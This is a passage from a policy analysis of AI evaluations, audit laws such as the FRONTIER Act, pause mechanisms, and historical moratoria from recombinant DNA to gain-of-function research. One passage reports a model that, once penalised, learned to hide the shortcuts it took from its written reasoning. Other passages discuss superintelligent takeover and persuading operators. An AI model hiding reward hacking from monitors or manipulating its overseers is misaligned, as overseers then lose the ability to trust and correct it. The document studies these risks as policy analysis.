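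Tests of dangerous abilities can overstate or understate what a model can do. AISI measures how far a model gets through simulated attacks, such as a 32-step intrusion into a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks have no defenders, so success there does not mean the model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI did not try every way to improve the performance of the open-weight models it tested, so a determined attacker might get better results from them.

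Researchers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Google described the weakness of this method in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, it accidentally penalised a model for taking shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. So a model can learn to hide a fault, and its reasoning may look clean only because training has removed the evidence.

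Outside evaluators can correct a developer that is too optimistic. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Since October, six METR staff have had access similar to an Anthropic employee's. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced a comparable arrangement with four organisations, including METR, and it can ask them to delay publication.

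Such access would be useful when a company changes its mind. On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later, it released such a model to the public with new safeguards. Those safeguards may well have been strong enough, but Anthropic made the decision alone. An evaluator who had tested the safeguards before and after could have told the public what had improved.

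In late 2026, developers and evaluators can find dangerous abilities, measure some safeguards and expose a misleading report, but they cannot show that a very capable model will not act against its operators in a situation nobody has tested. A government that ended a pause because a model had passed its tests would be relying on this limited evidence.

### Institutions that can change their rules

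Arrangements for outside evaluators are currently voluntary, so a company could end them if they became inconvenient. Legislators in the US and Europe want something more permanent. The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July.

The bill would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed auditor for AI safety. These developers have over $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The auditor would see unredacted records and examine both the models the company sells and how it uses its models internally. The Kill Switch Act leaves out models a company keeps to itself. The auditor would report to the Department of Commerce and the company at least every six months, and within seven days if it found that an earlier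 assurance no longer held.

Six months between reports is a long time, because the length of tasks that models can do grows tenfold a year and so roughly triples in that time. The seven-day rule makes up for much of this if the auditor is watching closely. If the auditor sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. Any suspension order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

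Developers would choose and pay their auditors, so they might be tempted to pick lenient ones. To counter this, the bill sets rules on conflicts of interest. It would also require the government to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the auditor had warned of the problem and the company ignored it. But victims could sue an auditor only for wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone, so a careless auditor would have little to lose except its licence. If there were only two or three licensed auditors, officials might hesitate to revoke a licence.

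Some parts of the FRONTIER Act would adapt well. Officials would review the safety requirements every year, and an auditor could lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. The definition of a frontier model is the weak point, because officials could raise its starting threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute but never lower it.

Raising the threshold would spare ordinary companies as large training runs become common. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take only about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, when the first review of the threshold would be due. Only Congress could then extend the law to cover that capability. The bill also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which is the exemption for militaries that Buterin expects from any such law.

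California has already adopted part of this model. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November his administration recommended going further, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would write baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of leaving each to write its own, and require independent testing during training, development and use.

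| | FRONTIER Act | California | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill introduced in July 2026 | SB 813 signed; baseline standards only recommended | In force |
| Who checks developers | Auditors licensed by the Department of Commerce | Independent verification organisations and registered auditors | The European Commission, with advice from independent scientists |
| How the rules can change | Yearly review of requirements; thresholds can only rise | Depends on the laws that follow the recommendations | The Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold and add models below it |

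The EU's rules are the most adaptable of the three on this point. They presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate an equally capable model that took less computation to train, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such models. This would let the Commission respond when a small developer has a dangerous model that a fixed threshold would miss. The Commission still needs enough skilled staff to notice in time. The AI Act also does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

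Permanent bodies can also make lasting mistakes. A regulator that has spent ten years checking large training runs may keep doing so after the danger has moved elsewhere, and established companies may like rules that only they can afford to meet. The rule that an auditor loses its licence when its methods become obsolete is a sensible protection against this, but the bill doesn't apply the same test to the department that issues the licences.

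### Whether defence can keep up

The best evidence that defence can keep up comes from computer security. One patch can protect every user of a program, proofs about software are getting easier to produce, and defenders get the leading models first when developers choose to share them. Glasswing suggests that repair is the limiting step, and money and better tools can speed it up. Buterin thinks that secure hardware and sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can do little damage, now make much better security possible.

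The opposing view is that an attacker has to succeed only once. If a health service updates 99% of its 1,000 machines, ten are still vulnerable. Similarly, if defences stopped 99% of serious attempts to start a pandemic, one attempt a year would lead to about one success a century. If cheap AI raised the number of attempts to 100 a year, one would succeed every year on average.

This is a good argument for keeping some restrictions alongside the defences. Screening DNA orders and guarding laboratories reduce the number of attempts, while clean air and fast vaccines reduce the harm from those that succeed. That combination has a reasonable chance of working against human attackers using models like today's, although the biological half is much further from being in place.

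Buterin's defences may not stop a superintelligent system, because they cover the routes to a takeover that people have thought of and such a system might find others. A proof covers only the properties someone thought to state. Nobody can test a defence against a superintelligence until a superintelligence exists. Hinton's objection that it could persuade the people in charge to help it also applies to the operators of any defence. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop anyone from building such a system.

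But a lasting ban gets harder to maintain as algorithms improve and the technology spreads. Buterin accepts that holding back a technology can work for a while, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far, but he does not expect it to work forever. He also fears that when attack is easier than defence, someone will offer to protect everyone and then stay in power permanently. The enforcers of a worldwide ban would need nearly as much power as such a protector.

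Defences would still be necessary under a ban, because criminals could keep using models they had already downloaded. Stronger defences would also make a ban easier to maintain, since a secure data centre is harder to take over for a secret training run and algorithms are harder to steal from secure developers. The main dispute is whether defences would be enough without a ban. They would not be enough if nobody can build a superintelligence that stays under human control.

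## How temporary measures end

A temporary measure may end before the defences and institutions that should follow it are ready. A durable measure can replace it, governments can keep renewing it, or it can lapse without a replacement. All three outcomes occur in five cases from biology and arms control, sometimes one after another in the same case.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biochemists learned to combine genes from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a harmless microbe carrying new genes might make people ill. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading scientists published a letter in *Science* asking for a moratorium on the research until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies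 and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The 150 scientists decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The guidelines matched the precautions to the danger, from ordinary laboratory practice for the safest experiments to airlocks and showers for the riskiest. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

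Legislators proposed legal controls, but none became law. NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. It could also amend them, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal. The guidelines lasted nearly half a century. In August 2026, NIH (2026) published a draft policy to replace them, which would cover all biohazards and relax the rules for low-risk work.

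This is the most encouraging of the five cases, but also the easiest. The danger turned out to be small, so officials could loosen the rules as they learned more. Nobody can assume that the dangers of AI will also turn out to be small.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

The US and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in November 1958 while they and Britain negotiated a ban. The moratorium was informal, and France, which had not joined it, carried out its first test in February 1960.

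The negotiators disagreed about verification. The US insisted on inspections, while the Soviet Union wanted to agree on a treaty first and discuss verification afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared inspections would reveal how much they had exaggerated the number of weapons they could deliver. The talks collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960. President Kennedy revived them the next spring, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the US followed two weeks later.

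Public fear of radioactive fallout from the new tests pushed governments back to the negotiations, as the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* describes. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. They still had not agreed on verification, so they allowed underground tests, which are the hardest to detect from abroad.

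The Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout and made testing more expensive, but the historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, judged that it did little to limit the superpowers' arms race. An AI agreement could end in a similar compromise if governments limit large training runs, which are fairly easy to see, but leave out research on better algorithms because it is harder to detect.

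### Missile launchers, 1972 to 1986

In May 1972 the US and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), freezing the number of launchers for long-range missiles. It took effect that October and was to last five years unless a more complete agreement replaced it sooner, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. Both countries could still modernise their missiles, and they fitted more warheads to each one. The limit on launchers did not cover those warheads, just as a limit on training compute does not cover better algorithms.

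Five years was too short to negotiate a successor. The talks continued under three US presidents, and when the agreement expired in October 1977, both countries said they would keep to it for the time being. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators planned to make progress by putting disputes over cruise missiles and mobile launchers into a temporary protocol to the successor, lasting about three years, and leaving the remaining disputes to SALT III.

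President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering the treaty. The Senate never ratified it. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* points out that international law still obliged both countries not to defeat the treaty's purpose. In 1986, President Reagan announced that the SALT limits would no longer restrict US forces.

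### Iran's nuclear programme, 2013 to 2015

On November 24, 2013, Iran and six world powers agreed on an interim deal in Geneva, the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013). Iran would freeze the most worrying parts of its nuclear programme and reverse some of them in return for limited relief from sanctions. The preamble made a comprehensive long-term agreement the goal, and the text set out that agreement's main elements. The deal would last six months, renewable by mutual consent. International inspectors would verify Iran's compliance, and a joint commission would monitor both sides.

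The six-month interim deal took effect in January 2014. The parties extended it several times, and each side took on additional commitments in July and November of that year, according to the Arms Control Association. They reached the comprehensive agreement in July 2015 but kept the interim obligations in force until October 18, when they began carrying out the new ones. The interim deal therefore lasted almost 21 months, with no gap between the two deals.

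The successor did not last. The US withdrew in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the agreed limits.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen better able to cause disease, often to learn how a pandemic might begin. In October 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause would last until officials adopted a new policy. First, an advisory board would draft recommendations and the National Academies would hold a conference to discuss them. Officials planned to finish this process within a year.

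The U.S. pause on funding gain-of-function virus research lasted 38 months. It stopped 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The pause ended on December 19, 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them. Experts welcomed the framework, but CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that it left open how scientists should publish their results responsibly. The department has reported only three projects that went through the review, two of which the pause had affected.

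The government wrote a broader policy in 2024. On May 5, 2025, the day before it would have taken effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and suspended federally funded research that might prove dangerous. The officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

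The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated July 20, 2026, 441 days after the order. It bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and lets an independent body review borderline ones. The suspension would continue until agencies had set up the reviews and published their own rules, which were due within another 180 days. The pause that began in 2014 now had a successor, but twelve years later the government was still using a temporary suspension for much of the same research.

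| Measure | Planned length | Actual length | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Until a conference | 7 months to the conference, 2 years to the guidelines | Replaced by guidelines that lasted nearly 50 years |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Informal, during talks on a treaty | 34 months | Lapsed; a partial ban followed 23 months later |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 5 years | 5 years, then informal observance | Expired; the Senate never ratified the successor |
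| Interim deal with Iran | 6 months | 21 months | Renewed, then replaced; the US left the successor in 2018 |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | Under 1 year | 38 months | Replaced; a new suspension began in 2025 |

### What made the difference

Everyone involved in these cases knew roughly what should come next, whether a treaty, a policy or a set of guidelines, but that was not enough by itself. The Iran negotiators had also agreed on the outline of the final deal, while the test-ban negotiators could not even agree on whether verification should come before or after the treaty.

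The test moratorium collapsed even though only three countries took part, while the DNA moratorium depended on laboratories in many countries. NIH's control of research money made the later DNA guidelines much easier to enforce. AI has no such dominant funder. The closest equivalent is probably the few companies that supply advanced chips.

Verification clearly helped the interim nuclear deal with Iran, and the lack of it made the nuclear test moratorium fragile. The biologists' moratorium held without inspectors, perhaps because a scientist who secretly broke it could gain little without publishing the result. An AI company can profit from a discovery it keeps secret, so it needs closer checks.

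The biologists and the Iran negotiators had definite, agreed work to finish during the pause. Such work can still overrun, as it did in the gain-of-function pause, when officials took more than three times as long as planned even though they had divided up the work and set a timetable in advance.

Some of the setbacks came from events outside the agreements, such as the spy plane and the invasion of Afghanistan. Such events are more likely during a longer pause. If the chance of a crisis that would end the talks is 10% each year, it is 19% over two years and 41% over five.

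These comparisons are weak evidence. Suppose we count the DNA and Iran cases as successes and the other three as failures. A feature assigned to each case by coin toss would match those results perfectly one time in 32, so someone who compared the cases on 30 irrelevant features should expect to find about one perfect match by luck. The cases are also famous and were chosen with their endings known, and it is debatable which of them count as successes. None was mainly about private companies competing for customers. The cases can suggest what to prepare for, but we can't use them to estimate how likely an AI pause is to end well.

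### What happens if nobody acts

Several legal devices affect how a measure ends. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review date requires officials to reconsider a measure, which continues unless they change it. A condition for resuming keeps a pause in place until a specified event, such as a regulator adopting rules. Automatic extension keeps a measure in force past its planned end until its replacement is ready. Because legislatures often fail to act, what happens when they do nothing matters a great deal.

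| AI measure | If nobody acts | How the result can change |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The testing programme ends after seven years | Congress renews it |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | The block on state rules ends after three years | Congress extends it |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | The moratorium continues | Congress passes laws that meet listed conditions and expressly end it |
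| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The pause on advanced AI continues | A new regulator is running and has rules and a process for reviewing models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A shutdown order continues | The government withdraws it or a court overturns it |
| Buterin's soft pause | Chips stay off | All three international bodies sign |

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, does the most to prepare a permanent replacement. Developers would have to take part in a government testing programme before releasing their most powerful models. Within 360 days, the secretary of energy would use the results to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, then update the recommendation every year.

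The bill's seven-year term is long for a measure based on training compute. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Congress would have to approve any new definition. As algorithms improve, the tests could miss dangerous models trained with less compute for years before the sunset clause took effect.

The sunset clause in the Great American AI Act applies to the block on state rules, as IAPP confirms. The block lasts three years, which gives Congress time to write lasting federal rules. If Congress fails, the states regain their powers, which is a better default than leaving AI unregulated indefinitely. But during those three years, a company that wants no rules at all gains from delay.

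Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has no end date. It would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. For example, the laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release and prevent new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills or harming the environment. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

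Nobody could easily prove that all those conditions had been met. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium anyway, because one Congress cannot bind the next. But 41 of the 100 senators can usually block a bill, so a minority could keep the moratorium in place after most legislators wanted it to end. The moratorium bill would at least limit how many chips accumulate in the US during the pause, which would reduce the jump in capability afterwards.

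Sanders and Casar chose a more achievable condition for their pause on advanced AI development, which would end when a new regulator was running and had established its rules. The regulator's officials would have a lot of influence over the timing. An administration could prolong the pause by leaving the agency short of staff, or end it sooner by quickly adopting weak rules. The bill's summary does not mention a deadline, and the gain-of-function case suggests that even a deadline might not prevent a long delay.

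Public appeals for a pause have been vaguer about when it would end. A 2023 open letter, cited in the data centre bill's findings, asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models for "at least 6 months" but set no condition for resuming. A later statement from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". It did not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached that consensus.

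Buterin expects a soft pause to last one or two years, but his mechanism would not end it then. All three bodies would have to sign before the chips could restart, so a dispute among them could extend the pause for years. An agreed procedure for restarting, such as a vote by two of the three after 18 months, would reduce that risk but weaken the protection if the dissenting body was right.

### Permanent powers and waiting out the deadline

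The cases here give limited support to the fear that emergency powers become permanent. The pauses restricted people who were eager to continue, such as scientists and generals, and who pressed for the pauses to end. A measure is more likely to become permanent when somebody powerful benefits from it. In the clearest example, the nuclear industry has repeatedly won extensions of the Price-Anderson Act, which limits its liability.

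An AI training pause would have rich opponents, so it is less likely to last too long than a cap on developers' liability or a government's power to cut off users. Sunset clauses are most useful for measures like the cap and the cut-off power, because the people who benefit would have to persuade a legislature to renew them.

The opposite fear is that a fixed end date rewards companies for waiting. Suppose a two-year pause costs a developer $500 million a month, and $2 billion of safety research would produce convincing evidence that its next model is safe. If that evidence would let the company resume six months early, the research saves it $3 billion, more than it costs. If the pause ends on the same date whatever the company does, the research saves it nothing, and the company would do better to stockpile chips for the restart.

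A condition for resuming gives a better incentive only if companies think they can meet it. If the research in the example had only a one-in-five chance of satisfying the regulator, its expected saving would fall to $600 million and the company would not pay for it. Existing tests cannot show that a very capable model is safe in every situation, so a strict condition might be impossible to meet. Officials would then face pressure to continue the pause indefinitely or accept poor evidence.

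Combining conditions for resuming with an expiry date could reduce both dangers. Developers could resume when independent evaluators confirmed that they had met published conditions, and the pause would expire for everyone after two years unless the legislature voted to renew it. Renewals could be short, perhaps six months, with a public report before each vote. If the legislature missed the date, one automatic extension of a few weeks would stop the pause from ending by accident. An order against a single company needs a much shorter limit, because one official can issue it and the company has less political support than a whole industry.

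The planned length should also allow for delay. If the policy meant to replace a two-year AI pause took three times as long as planned, as the gain-of-function policy did, it would be ready after six years, when most of the stopgaps would no longer work. Starting work on the replacement before the pause would help. Berg had organised a conference on biological hazards in January 1973, so biologists had been discussing laboratory safety for 18 months before their moratorium began.
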